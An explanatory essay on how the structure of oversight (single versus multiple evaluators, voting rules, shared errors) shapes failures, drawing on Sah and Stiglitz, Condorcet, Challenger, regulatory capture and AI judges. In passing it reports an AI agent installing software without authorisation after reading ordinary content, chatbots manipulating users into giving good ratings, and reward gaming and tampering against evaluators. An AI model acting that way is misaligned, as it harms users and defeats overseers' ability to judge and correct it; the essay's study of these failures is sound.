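# Centralised and Distributed Oversight: How the Structure of Correction Shapes Its Failures

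## Overseers, their standards and how they can be arranged

Oversight means judging what a person, an organisation or a machine does, and correcting it when the judgement is unfavourable. Bank examiners, appeal courts and drug regulators do this work, and increasingly so do AI models that score the answers of other AI models. Under centralised oversight, one overseer, or a group that shares one standard and one source of error, decides what to correct. Under distributed oversight, several overseers judge separately and no single one settles the outcome in every case. Both arrangements fail, often in different ways, and the differences matter most when the standard is wrong.

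### The parts of a correction system

Any system of correction has five parts. An overseen party acts. An overseer, which may be a person, a body or a machine, judges the act. Its judgment serves a goal, such as safe medicines or fair sentences. The standard the overseer applies, called its evaluation function, may differ from that goal and from the written rules. The overseer also holds, or can call on, a power to correct, such as the power to refuse, halt, recall, retrain or reverse.

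The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes much the same thing as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a hospital example. An AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans, and radiologists act on the marks. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for changes in how the tool performs. These overseers monitor and intervene, and to intervene they need enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough influence to correct it.

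Some writers use "oversight" more narrowly. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" for preventing failures before or during operation, and "oversight" for work done mostly after the event or at the level of policy. The broad sense is more useful for comparing structures, since one overseer or many can approve actions beforehand or inspect them afterwards. Manheim and Homewood's main requirement, that an overseer must be able to detect failures, applies in either sense.

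It is also common for overseers to detect problems they have no power to correct. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares the US Food and Drug Administration, which can recall a medical device or withdraw its authorisation, with the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models. As of early 2026 the institute could publish what it found but could not block a release or require a change. Rost places the voluntary safety commitments of AI companies at the far end of the range, where a company oversees itself by defining what safety means, measuring itself against that definition and interpreting the result.

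### A body that approves releases

An overseer might be a body that approves or refuses releases of a risky product, such as a drug, a pesticide or an AI model. A developer submits a file of test results, and the body compares it with its standard to reach a decision. Its goal is to keep harmful products from the public and let good ones through, so it can make two kinds of mistake. A false approval lets through a product the body should have stopped, and a false rejection stops one it should have let through. At first a single evaluator does all of this, and later the body hires four more.

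Hiring five evaluators leaves most of the structure undecided. All five may read every file, or each may read a fifth of them. Stopping a release may take one refusal or three. The evaluators may come from five different laboratories, or they may all have learned the job from the one who was there first.

### Three questions about structure

The Local Public Sector Alliance (LPSA) reports in its *Glossary* (2024) that no set of definitions of decentralisation has authority across law, economics, political science and public administration. The OECD treats decentralisation as having several dimensions, which fiscal figures alone cannot measure. For oversight, it helps to ask separately how many overseers judge the same conduct, how many can stop or change something, and how much the overseers share.

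The important number is how many overseers judge each decision. If the five evaluators divide the files among themselves, each file still has only one judge. If all five read every file, the body has redundancy. This means that several overseers do the same job, so one can fail without the whole body failing.

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) calls an agent responsible for a harm if, at some point before it happened, the agent had a strategy that would have avoided it whatever the others did. A procedure has "k-oversight" if at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. In the paper's example, three factories stand among three lakes. Each must dump its waste into one of two lakes, and two loads in the same lake kill the fish. When the factories act in turn, the first two can leave the third with only fatal options, although neither could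 have guaranteed the safety of the fish, so nobody is responsible when the fish die. If one company controls the second and third factories, someone is always responsible for such a harm, because the company can always coordinate the two to prevent it. In a larger version with six factories, two agents are enough to guarantee that two are responsible for any harm, and having three agents does not raise that number. Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever k-oversight is possible, k agents are enough to provide it.

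Under their definition, responsibility in the approval body depends on the voting rule, even when the number of evaluators stays the same. Suppose the five evaluators vote in turn on a harmful product. If any one of them can veto it, all five are responsible for a false approval. If the majority decides and all five vote yes, none of them is responsible, because no single refusal would have guaranteed a different result.

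The power to refuse does not help, however, if an evaluator does not see the problem. If five evaluators with vetoes all misread the same test, all five will approve. This is a common-cause failure, in which one shared cause makes several safeguards fail at once, and it is why the third question is about what overseers share. They can share standards, data, funding or training. James Madison had a similar list in *The Federalist 51* (1788), an essay defending the proposed US constitution. He argued that each department of government should have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. They should not depend on the others for their pay, or their independence would be "merely nominal". Madison also wanted the two branches of the legislature to have different methods of election and different principles of action.

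*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) examines an incident in which an AI agent installed software without authorisation after reading ordinary content. A second agent caught the installation the next morning. This agent ran on another company's model, had not seen the content that set off the first, and worked at a different time. It removed the software but missed a corrupted registry and 107 unauthorised directories, which a forensic review found days later. One incident cannot show which of the three separations between the agents led to the detection, which was only partial even with all three.

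One measure of the degree of sharing is the effective number of overseers, which is the number of independent overseers that would give as much information as the actual, correlated group. A body with five evaluators might have an effective number close to five or barely above one.

### Nine judges, many offices, a ladder of courts

Three familiar arrangements all look distributed from outside, and they give quite different answers.

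| Arrangement | Who judges a given case | Who can stop or change the outcome | What the overseers share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine AI judges on one base model, deciding by majority | All nine | The majority; no judge alone | Training data, most or all of the model, often the instructions |
| National agency with local offices | One office | That office, and headquarters if it steps in | Handbook, budget, management |
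| Courts with appeals | One court, then a higher one if a party appeals | Each court in its turn | Statutes, precedent, legal training, much of the evidence |

Developers use AI judges largely because human review of every action would be too expensive, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains. Cheaper AI models serve instead as judges during training and as monitors once a system is in use. A developer can easily run nine copies of one judge, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns that instances with the same weights (the numbers that training fixes inside a model) can fail in the same way, and panels of AI judges do share many errors. If the nine copies also work from the same instructions, the panel is still centralised oversight.

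The national agency has many evaluators, but any one applicant meets only one of them, and a common handbook does not guarantee a common standard. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues describe a customer of a financial firm who accidentally sent the same application to two offices. The staff were supposed to follow the same guidelines, but the two offices returned very different quotes. An agency like this has one source of systematic error, the handbook, and as many sources of scatter as it has offices. The software that American courts use to predict reoffending is closer to real distribution. Rost describes how states choose among several tools and make their own decisions about adopting them, so no single failure can compromise the whole country. The drawback is that no body monitors the tools across states or collects reports of their errors.

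In a court system with appeals, several overseers judge the same case in turn, and each has power over the result. The higher court usually sees only what a dissatisfied party brings to it, so an error that suits both sides goes no further. The courts also share their law, so a mistaken precedent from the highest court becomes the standard that every court below applies. This is still distributed oversight by the definition above, because most cases end before they reach the highest court, but a single bad ruling from that court can centralise much of it.

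### Noise, drift, gaming and capture

A standard can fail its goal in several ways, including through bias and noise. In Evan Nesterak's interview *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman defines noise as unwanted variability in judgements. Bias is the average error, and the mean squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared. If evaluators' scores are on average 3 points too generous and have a standard deviation of 4, the mean squared error is 9 plus 16, or 25. Averaging five independent scores reduces the noise term from 16 to 3.2 but leaves the bias term at 9. Noise is not visible in a single judgement, so Kahneman recommends a "noise audit", in which many people judge the same case. At one insurer, executives expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the audit found a difference of about 55 percent.

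An evaluation function drifts when it moves away from its goal without anyone's interest steering it. The standards of a whole crowd can shift together. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses votes from people who compare pairs of AI answers and can declare both bad. Seventeen of eighteen unchanged models drew a significantly growing share of "both are bad" votes, and the average rise was 1.40 percentage points a month. Most of that rise came from voters becoming harder to please, since subtracting the trend in votes on the other unchanged models left only 0.19 points. This counts as drift if the votes are meant to measure quality on a fixed scale, but it may not if they are meant to record what users now want.

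Fixed cases can expose such movement in a machine as well. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having an AI judge periodically rescore a fixed set of items with human labels. Because the items and labels stay the same, any shift in the scores must come from the judge. The labels act as an external anchor, a source of truth that does not share the overseers' errors, provided the people who wrote them judged correctly.

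In gaming, the overseen party leaves the standard unchanged but finds conduct that scores well without serving the goal. AI researchers call this "specification gaming". *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) attributes to Krakovna and colleagues a definition of the term as satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. A developer who tunes a pesticide only to the three species in the approval test is gaming the test.

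An overseer is captured when an interested party, usually the one it oversees, steers its standard or verdicts. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) require "intent and action" by the industry, because a rule that benefits an industry could also result from coincidence, honest mistakes or bureaucratic drift. They ask for three pieces of evidence: an account of the public interest that others could refute, a policy shift away from that interest and towards the industry's, and deliberate action by the industry strong enough to explain much of the shift. They also distinguish weak capture, where the public still benefits from the regulation, from strong capture, where it would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement.

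Their test is demanding, and they concede that it may miss real cases, but it helps in assessing a famous letter. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it grew older, and that the wise course was to use it. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only one interested man's prediction. In the terms used above, Olney forecast drift and recommended capture, and the letter cannot show that either took place.

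### Where the categories blur

An evaluator can learn its standard from the overseen party's own outputs. The approval body might train an AI model to screen files, using the developer's past files as examples of good work, and the screener might then give that developer's style higher scores. If nobody intended this, it is drift, and a chain of such models can make it worse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes AI models that evaluate one another and come to agree more with each other and less with human judgement, for instance by scoring fluency above accuracy. If the developer picked the files to make the screener more lenient, it is capture. If the screener stays fixed and the developer learns to write in the style it scores highly, it is gaming. The resulting approvals could be identical in all three cases, so to tell them apart an investigator needs to know who chose the training files,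 why, and whether the screener's scores on fixed cases have changed.

Intent is a poor guide when the overseen party is an AI system. AI researchers instead distinguish between exploiting a standard and interfering with how it is applied. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses "reward gaming" for exploiting a flaw in the standard and "reward tampering" for interfering with the process that computes the score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends tampering to an agent that influences how its evaluator learns. Tampering is closer to capture than gaming is, and one can identify it without knowing a machine's motives. The boundary between gaming and tampering is not sharp, however. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studies chatbots that manipulate users into giving good ratings,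 which earlier work had classed as tampering. The 2024 paper calls it "feedback gaming" because the chatbots exploited weaknesses in how users rate and did not lastingly change what users value, but it acknowledges that the mathematics allows either interpretation.

Dependence on the overseen party does not in itself amount to any of the four. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that regulators mostly work after the event, from information and analysis that the regulated firm supplies. Such a regulator may still hold the right standard and apply it honestly. But the firm can easily game the standard by leaving out a bad trial, and it can more slowly capture the regulator by teaching it which risks are worth asking about.

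### Two opposing intuitions

Many people distrust a single evaluator. If its test misses a type of flaw, products with that flaw reach the public, and anyone who wins over the evaluator faces no other check. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), on the balance of power around AI, warns that too much centralisation creates brittle single points of failure, but also that distributed systems cope badly with shocks that hit the whole system. Madison's remedy for concentrated power was to give the holders of each office both the means and the personal motive to resist the others.

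Alexander Hamilton, writing in *The Federalist 70* (1788) for the same constitution, argued that more than one person at the head of the executive "tends to conceal faults, and destroy responsibility". Hamilton's evidence came from New York, where the governor and a council made appointments together. When scandalous appointments came to light, the governor blamed the council, the council blamed the governor's nominations, and the public could not tell whom to punish. Psychologists later studied a related effect called diffusion of responsibility. In philosophy, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) allows for several human supervisors in its design but considers only one, because its account of responsibility does not extend easily to more.

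Hamilton was defending a single executive and was content to have many legislators, so his argument applies to an approval body only by analogy. But his claim about numbers bears on the five evaluators. He thought people would suspect a lone official and watch him closely, while a group gives security only if it is too large to conspire. He considered even a council of a dozen small enough for an artful leader to unite.

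## How the rule for combining verdicts trades one error for another

Hamilton's objection to councils was about how many people should share a power. Once a body has settled on a number, it still has to choose a rule for combining its members' verdicts. The choice matters even if every member is honest, equally able and independent of the others, and in that simple case one can calculate its effects exactly.

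### Two evaluators

The usual starting point is *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984), which compares economies where authority is concentrated with economies where many firms decide for themselves. In its model, an evaluator accepts each proposed project with probability p. Evaluators have some skill, so p is higher for good projects than for bad ones.

In what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, a lower bureau looks at every project and forwards those it accepts to a higher bureau. A project goes ahead only if both accept it, so if each accepts it with probability p, the chance of acceptance is p². In a polyarchy, two firms judge separately, and a project that one rejects goes to the other. It fails only if both reject it, so the chance of acceptance is 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p².

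The gap between the two probabilities is 2p(1 − p), which is positive unless p is 0 or 1. A polyarchy therefore accepts more of the good projects and more of the bad ones, so it makes fewer false rejections and more false approvals than a hierarchy. If the evaluators never made mistakes, the two structures would perform identically.

(Statisticians' names for these errors cause confusion here. A Type I error in Sah and Stiglitz is the rejection of a good project, while *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas* uses "Type I" for errors of commission.)

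Sah and Stiglitz treat the hierarchy as centralised and the polyarchy as decentralised, which fits oversight awkwardly. Both systems can have two overseers judging a project, but in the hierarchy either overseer alone can stop it, while in the polyarchy either alone can approve it. Anyone who proposes to spread an approval body's power more widely should say whether they mean the power to refuse or the power to approve, because spreading one leads to the opposite error from spreading the other.

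To see which system does better, suppose that a share α of the projects is good, that a good one gains x₁ and a bad one loses x₂, and that an evaluator accepts good projects with probability p₁ and bad ones with probability p₂. The polyarchy's advantage per project is then

2[αx₁p₁(1 − p₁) − (1 − α)x₂p₂(1 − p₂)].

With equal numbers of good and bad projects and equal stakes, this is positive when p₁ + p₂ < 1, so the polyarchy does better if each evaluator is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. The better rule therefore offsets the evaluators' own strictness or leniency.

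Two evaluators combined under the wrong rule can do worse than one. If a system's score is the percentage of good projects it accepts minus the percentage of bad ones, a strict evaluator who accepts 70 percent of good projects and 10 percent of bad ones scores 60. Two such evaluators score 72 as a polyarchy, which accepts 91 percent of the good projects and 19 percent of the bad, but only 48 as a hierarchy, which accepts 49 percent and 1 percent. With lenient evaluators who accept 90 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones, the hierarchy scores 72 and the polyarchy 48. If each evaluator is wrong 10 percent of the time in both directions, one evaluator, the hierarchy and the polyarchy all score 80, so adding a second evaluator only changes which error is more common.

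The case for the polyarchy is stronger when more of the projects are good, when a good one gains more, or when a bad one loses less. Sah and Stiglitz thought these conditions were the more plausible ones, but they were writing about investment projects, where a rejected idea may be a lost opportunity and a bad one often costs no more than the money put into it. The harm from a bad drug can far exceed the benefit from a good one, which favours the hierarchy. Sah and Stiglitz also expect inventors to work on whatever the system is likely to accept, so an approval body that relaxes its rule may receive a different mix of applications.

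### Three evaluators and a choice of rule

A third evaluator makes a compromise possible. Suppose the approval body has three independent evaluators, and each misjudges 10 percent of harmful products and 10 percent of good ones. Unanimity means all three must approve.

| Approval requires | False approvals, per 1,000 harmful products | False rejections, per 1,000 good products |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator, working alone | 100 | 100 |
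| All three (unanimity) | 1 | 271 |
| Any one of three | 271 | 1 |
| Two of three (majority) | 28 | 28 |

Suppose three evaluators each misjudge 10 percent of harmful products and 10 percent of good ones, and their errors are independent. If approval must be unanimous, a harmful product gets through only when all three are wrong, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. A good product needs three correct verdicts, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent, so the body wrongly rejects the other 27.1 percent. If one approval is enough, the body approves 27.1 percent of harmful products and rejects 0.1 percent of good ones. Under majority rule, it errs when at least two evaluators are wrong, which happens 2.8 percent of the time for both kinds of product. Counting all mistakes equally, unanimity does worse than a single evaluator, with 272 mistakes against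 200 across 1,000 harmful and 1,000 good products.

Accepting a bad project and rejecting a good one may not matter equally. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the model to any committee of n members that approves a project when at least k of them do. It defines β as the total loss the bad projects would cause if all were accepted, divided by the total gain from the good ones. If β is 1 and evaluators are equally prone to both errors, majority rule is best. If β is above 1 and evaluators are more prone to accept bad projects than to reject good ones, the best rule requires more agreement than a majority. If both conditions are reversed, it requires less.

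With the three evaluators, unanimity and majority rule differ only on files that get exactly two approvals. A good product gets exactly two approvals 24.3 percent of the time and a harmful one 2.7 percent, a ratio of nine to one, so refusing these files is better only if β is above 9. By the same reasoning, requiring just one approval is best only if β is below one ninth. If half the files are harmful, a false approval has to be more than nine times as bad as a false rejection for unanimity to be the better rule. That ratio is plausible for some drugs but not for a new typeface on road signs.

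A larger committee can reduce both errors if its rule changes with its size. With five of the same evaluators, requiring four approvals gives 0.05 percent false approvals and 8.1 percent false rejections, both lower than with the unanimous three. Requiring all five would raise false rejections to 41 percent. This agrees with Sah and Stiglitz's general result that the best required number of approvals rises with the size of the committee, but by less than the number of members added.

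More evaluators also means more work, but less so if they read in sequence and stop once the outcome is settled. A committee of three reads every file three times. If the three read in sequence under unanimity, they can stop at the first refusal, so a harmful product takes 1.11 readings on average and a good one 2.71. A body that receives mostly harmful products can therefore use a unanimous rule with few extra readings. Under the any-one rule the figures swap, because the evaluators can stop at the first approval.

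Dividing the files among the evaluators takes even less work and spreads the risk of a poor evaluator, but it gives up redundancy. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, compares this with dividing a fortune among several investment managers picked at random. Results are the same on average as with one manager, but they vary less. If half the available evaluators are wrong 5 percent of the time and half 15 percent, a body with one evaluator has an even chance of a bad one. With three evaluators, the chance that all are bad is one in eight. Sah argues that this steadiness is especially valuable where one bad spell does lasting damage.

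### Condorcet's theorem

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet had worked out the majority case two centuries earlier in his *Essai sur l'application de l'analyse à la probabilité des décisions* (1785), where he looked for ways to make majority decisions correct more often. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets it out, concerns a majority vote between two options. The basic version assumes that voters are equally competent, each with the same probability above one half of being right, and independent, so that one voter's mistake makes another's no more or less likely.

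Two conclusions follow, which Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann separate in *Jury theorems*. The first is that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, and the second is that a huge group is practically certain to be right. If each evaluator is wrong 10 percent of the time, a majority vote is wrong 2.8 percent of the time with three members, 0.9 percent with five and 0.3 percent with seven. If each is right only 60 percent of the time, a majority vote is right 64.8 percent of the time with three members and about 98 percent with 101. But if each is right 40 percent of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35.2 percent of the time, and adding more members makes the group worse.

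For oversight, the competence condition has to hold for harmful products taken separately. If evaluators approve 95 percent of good products and 60 percent of harmful ones, and the two kinds are equally common, each evaluator is right more than two thirds of the time. Yet a large panel deciding by majority will approve almost everything. Good products will get about 95 percent of the votes and harmful ones about 60, so a rule requiring 80 percent, which Sah and Stiglitz's adjustable k allows, would separate them.

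Real juries do not fit the theorem directly. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet’s Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) notes that American criminal juries must be unanimous and that jurors confer before they decide. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that Condorcet's two assumptions are also in tension. Evaluators who share evidence and training, for example, may each judge better but are then more likely to make the same mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that larger groups are more reliable but reject the claim that huge ones are infallible, which they call an artefact of unjustified premises.

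Sah gives a more practical reason to doubt that an organisation can be infallible. In engineering, the Moore-Shannon theorem shows that unreliable components in the right arrangement can form a completely reliable system, but this takes infinitely many components and so has an infinite cost. People also distort the information they pass to one another, so a group of fallible evaluators would not be infallible even if evaluators cost nothing.

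### A test on mutual funds

A model this simple could be mathematically correct and still describe real organisations poorly, because colleagues defer to one another and bosses get their way. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) was the first large test of the model, using 609 American mutual funds that made 153,457 decisions to buy a stock between late 2004 and early 2007. Funds suit this test because their filings show what they bought and, when compared with the stocks they usually trade, what they passed over. Csaszar counted a purchase as an error if the stock then did worse than the average of those the fund could have bought, and a neglected stock as an omission if it did better.

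Analysts' descriptions showed how each fund decided. In 52 funds, any one of several managers could buy alone. In 233 the managers had to agree, and 324 had a single manager. The first two groups differed as Sah and Stiglitz predicted. Funds where one manager's approval was enough bought an average of 26 stocks a quarter, against 16 in funds where the managers had to agree. They also missed fewer good stocks and bought more bad ones. Funds with a single manager fell in between, but their differences from the unanimous funds were not statistically significant.

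This is decent evidence for the direction of the trade but weak evidence for its size. Structure alone explained about half a percent of the variation in omissions, though stock prices are so close to random that no factor could explain much. Csaszar also had to guess in places, assuming that two managers had to agree if a description named them without saying how they worked together. And the funds weren't assigned their structures at random, so managers who liked to buy widely may have preferred to work alone.

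### The case for duplication in government

Public administrators have long seen duplication as waste. Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* cites a 2011 count by the US Government Accountability Office that found more than a hundred federal programmes for surface transport and eighty-two for teacher quality. More than a dozen agencies share responsibility for food safety. Most scholars who write about such overlap want to reduce it.

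Martin Landau, a political scientist, defended duplication among agencies in *Redundancy, Rationality and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). His argument rests on the theory of reliable machines. If agencies fail randomly and independently, duplication protects the public against the failure of any one of them. Airliners that can fly on one engine have two or more for the same reason. If three agencies each independently fail to deliver a service 10 percent of the time, all three fail together only 0.1 percent of the time.

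Landau's argument depends on failures being independent, and they often aren't. It also treats the agencies' conduct as fixed, whereas Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objects that agencies choose how hard to work and may have aims of their own. Doran attributes the extent of duplication in government to congressional committees, which have overlapping responsibilities and protect their own programmes. Doran calls the result an accident, so the duplication doesn't show that governments have taken Landau's advice.

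Landau's insurance is the any-one rule, which limits where it is useful. It works well when the main danger is that nobody acts. Food stamps and the earned income tax credit both relieve poverty, so a family that one programme misses may still get help from the other. But a second agency with the power to approve drugs would approve some good drugs that the first had refused, along with some harmful ones that the first had stopped.

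*Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) extended Landau's theory to cover both errors. Units in series, where each must consent, guard against acting when one should not, while units in parallel, where any one can act, guard against failing to act when one should. Suppose each evaluator is independently wrong 10 percent of the time. Putting two in series cuts false approvals of a product to 1 percent but raises false rejections to 19 percent, and putting two in parallel does the reverse. A body that fears both errors can combine the structures. If four evaluators form two pairs and a product needs approval from at least one member of each pair, the rates are 3.6 percent for false approvals and 2.0 percent for false rejections, both lower than a single evaluator's 10 percent.

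Politics often decides which error an agency guards against. Heimann's *Acceptable Risks* (1997) compares NASA with the Food and Drug Administration and its handling of new AIDS drugs. Political superiors tell such agencies both to avoid holding back valuable technology and to prevent major accidents. An agency with a fixed number of reviewers cannot fully meet both demands, so it is likely to favour whichever one its superiors are pressing at the time.

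### The launch of Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. An O-ring, a rubber seal in a joint of the right-hand booster rocket, had leaked hot gas, which led to the destruction of the fuel tank. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had warned of this danger in cold weather. Thiokol's managers did not support their engineers' conclusions, according to the sociology site The Society Pages, and NASA went ahead with the launch.

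In Heimann's terms the launch was a false approval, the error that checks in series are there to prevent. It therefore matters how many separate checks could have stopped an unsafe shuttle, and how many of those NASA had weakened. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the disaster for years and later worked on the official investigation of the next one. In *System Effects*, she reports that NASA had cut its safety staff while the number of flights rose, and had passed more of the safety work to contractors. The safety office depended for its money and authority on the organisation it was supposed to check. Congress decided NASA's funding every year, and keeping to the launch schedule helped to secure it, so everyone could see what NASA stood to lose from a needless delay.

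On paper, though, NASA still had plenty of checks in series. Before each flight, engineering judgements about risk went through a four-tier Flight Readiness Review that was formal, adversarial and open to all. If each tier had independently passed one unsafe shuttle in ten, only one in ten thousand would have got through all four. Yet the review repeatedly cleared the shuttle to fly with a damaged seal that everyone at the agency knew about.

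Vaughan's explanation is that the reviewers' idea of a safe seal had changed. Before the first shuttle flight, the engineers had classed the joint as an acceptable risk, to be fixed rather than redesigned, and the flight seemed to confirm their judgment. Vaughan's book on the launch describes how their confidence came to rest on a "belief in redundancy", because each joint had a second O-ring behind the first. Later flights came back with eroded rings, but a flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, which seemed to show that the engineers had understood the problem. When erosion became frequent, they took the pattern as a sign that the machine was working as expected. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Each decision looked reasonable compared with the last, and every safe return made the next approval easier. In this report's terms, this is drift, although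 schedule pressure contributed to it.

The four tiers could not correct the drift because the upper ones relied on the project groups for information and analysis. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", and it does not require anyone to hide anything. The four votes in the review therefore reflected little more than one source of judgement. An outside safety panel was more independent, but it inspected too rarely.

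Vaughan's theory of normalisation explains why reviewers with the power to refuse kept approving, which a count of checks does not. It also explains why more reviewers of the same kind might not have helped. The theory is less helpful for judging how many refusals NASA should have wanted, or what the programme would have lost by them. Shuttles had anomalies on every mission, and a rule that grounded the fleet for each one would have ended the programme. NASA did stop flights for defects it considered clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. Heimann's framework is more useful for deciding how much more caution was justified, because that decision requires an estimate of both errors, approving unsafe flights and refusing safe ones.

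How many checks seem worthwhile depends on how common people think unsafe launches are. In an appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that with special care a booster might fail less than once in 100 flights, but that one in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Each shuttle had two boosters, which doubles the risk. NASA officials replied that on a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Someone who believes that figure will think β is tiny and almost every extra check is a waste. A drifting standard can therefore make a weaker structure seem sensible.

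In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Slater and Pomeroy (2024) criticise earlier analyses as too narrow because they often settled on single causes, such as the normalisation of deviance. They instead map decisions across NASA and its contractors. Their criticism applies better to popular versions of Vaughan's theory than to Vaughan, who gives schedule pressure and structural secrecy as much weight as the normalisation of deviance.

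After Challenger, NASA let engineers take part in every level of the readiness review instead of only the lower ones, and astronauts joined in signing the final approval. In 2003 the agency lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam debris struck it during launch. Foam had been coming off for years, and managers had grown used to that too. This supports Vaughan, since the additional participants had not stopped the same kind of drift. But the Presidential Commission had also asked for a safety office with its own funds and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA set up the office without that authority, and the safety staff at its centres still drew their money from the activities they oversaw. Because NASA never created an independent power to refuse, Columbia is poor evidence about what one would have done.

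## Why duplicate safeguards fail together

Challenger's backup O-rings were in the same joints as the primary ones, so both were exposed to the same cold. Evaluators can also share a weakness, and when they do, multiplying their error rates does not give the probability that they are all wrong. Engineers in nuclear power and software have spent decades working out how to estimate that probability.

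### The beta-factor model

Duplicate safeguards can fail together when they share a design, a maintenance crew, a room or a power supply. A technician who misreads the manual, for instance, may set both of a reactor's backup pumps wrongly. Nuclear engineers have led the study of these common-cause failures, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, which dates the first guideline on modelling them to the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975.

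The simplest model of this splits each safeguard's failures into two kinds. A fraction β (beta) comes from causes that strike every safeguard at once, and the rest are independent. If each of two safeguards fails with probability q, the chance that both fail is about

βq + [(1 − β)q]².

Suppose each safeguard fails 1 percent of the time and a tenth of those failures are shared (β = 0.1). The first term is then 0.1 percent and the second is 0.0081 percent, so both safeguards fail together about 0.11 percent of the time. If they were independent, the figure would be 0.01 percent. Almost all of the risk is in the shared term, so a third safeguard lowers it only from 0.108 to 0.100 percent, and no number of further ones can bring it below 0.1 percent. That limit is the joint failure rate of one and a half independent safeguards, because 0.01 to the power of 1.5 is 0.001. Halving β while keeping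 two safeguards would lower the risk to 0.059 percent, so an engineer with two safeguards gains much more by separating them than by adding a third.

Shared errors also change how well a voting rule prevents mistakes. Suppose the approval body's three evaluators, who each misjudge 10 percent of products, share a tenth of their errors. If all three must approve a product, about 11 of every 1,000 harmful products get through, compared with 1 if the errors were independent. The body still wrongly rejects about 254 of every 1,000 good products, compared with 271 if the errors were independent. Majority rule gives about 33 errors of each kind instead of 28. Shared errors bring every rule's results closer to those of a single evaluator, who makes 100 errors of each kind per 1,000. A body that requires unanimity therefore loses some of its protection but still makes nearly all of its extra wrongful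 rejections.

The model is crude, since it assumes that a shared cause disables either every safeguard or none. A real cause might disable two out of four, and nuclear risk analysts often use models with separate probabilities for two failures, three failures and so on. They also have to estimate β from records of past failures, and rare events leave few records. The shared term is still too large to ignore. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, includes it when assessing how serious a fault at a plant is. Its analysts raise both the failure probability of the faulty component and the probability that its duplicates have the same problem, and the second adjustment often accounts for a substantial part of the added risk.

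### Some inputs are harder than others

The beta-factor model assumes shared causes but doesn't explain why two safeguards would fail together if different people built them in different places. That question became pressing in software. A mechanical part usually fails because it wears out, but a fault in a program is there from the start, so every copy of the program fails on the same input. The proposed remedy was N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the program from the same specification and the system takes the majority's answer. Its supporters hoped that versions written independently would fail independently.

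Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that the second kind of independence does not follow from the first. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. Later writers call this the difficulty of the input. If two programs come from this population at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ² over all inputs. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so

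P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the chance that one random program fails on a random input, so the first term is the prediction if failures are independent. The second term is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40 percent of the time, and under another 60 percent. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 percent of the time instead of 25. Neither coin affects the other. Seeing one tail makes it more likely that the condition is the one that favours tails.

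The effect is much larger when difficult inputs are rare but very difficult. Suppose every program fails half the time on the same 1 percent of inputs and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5 percent of inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025 percent of inputs. Instead, they fail together on a quarter of the difficult inputs, or 0.25 percent of the total, which is 100 times as often.

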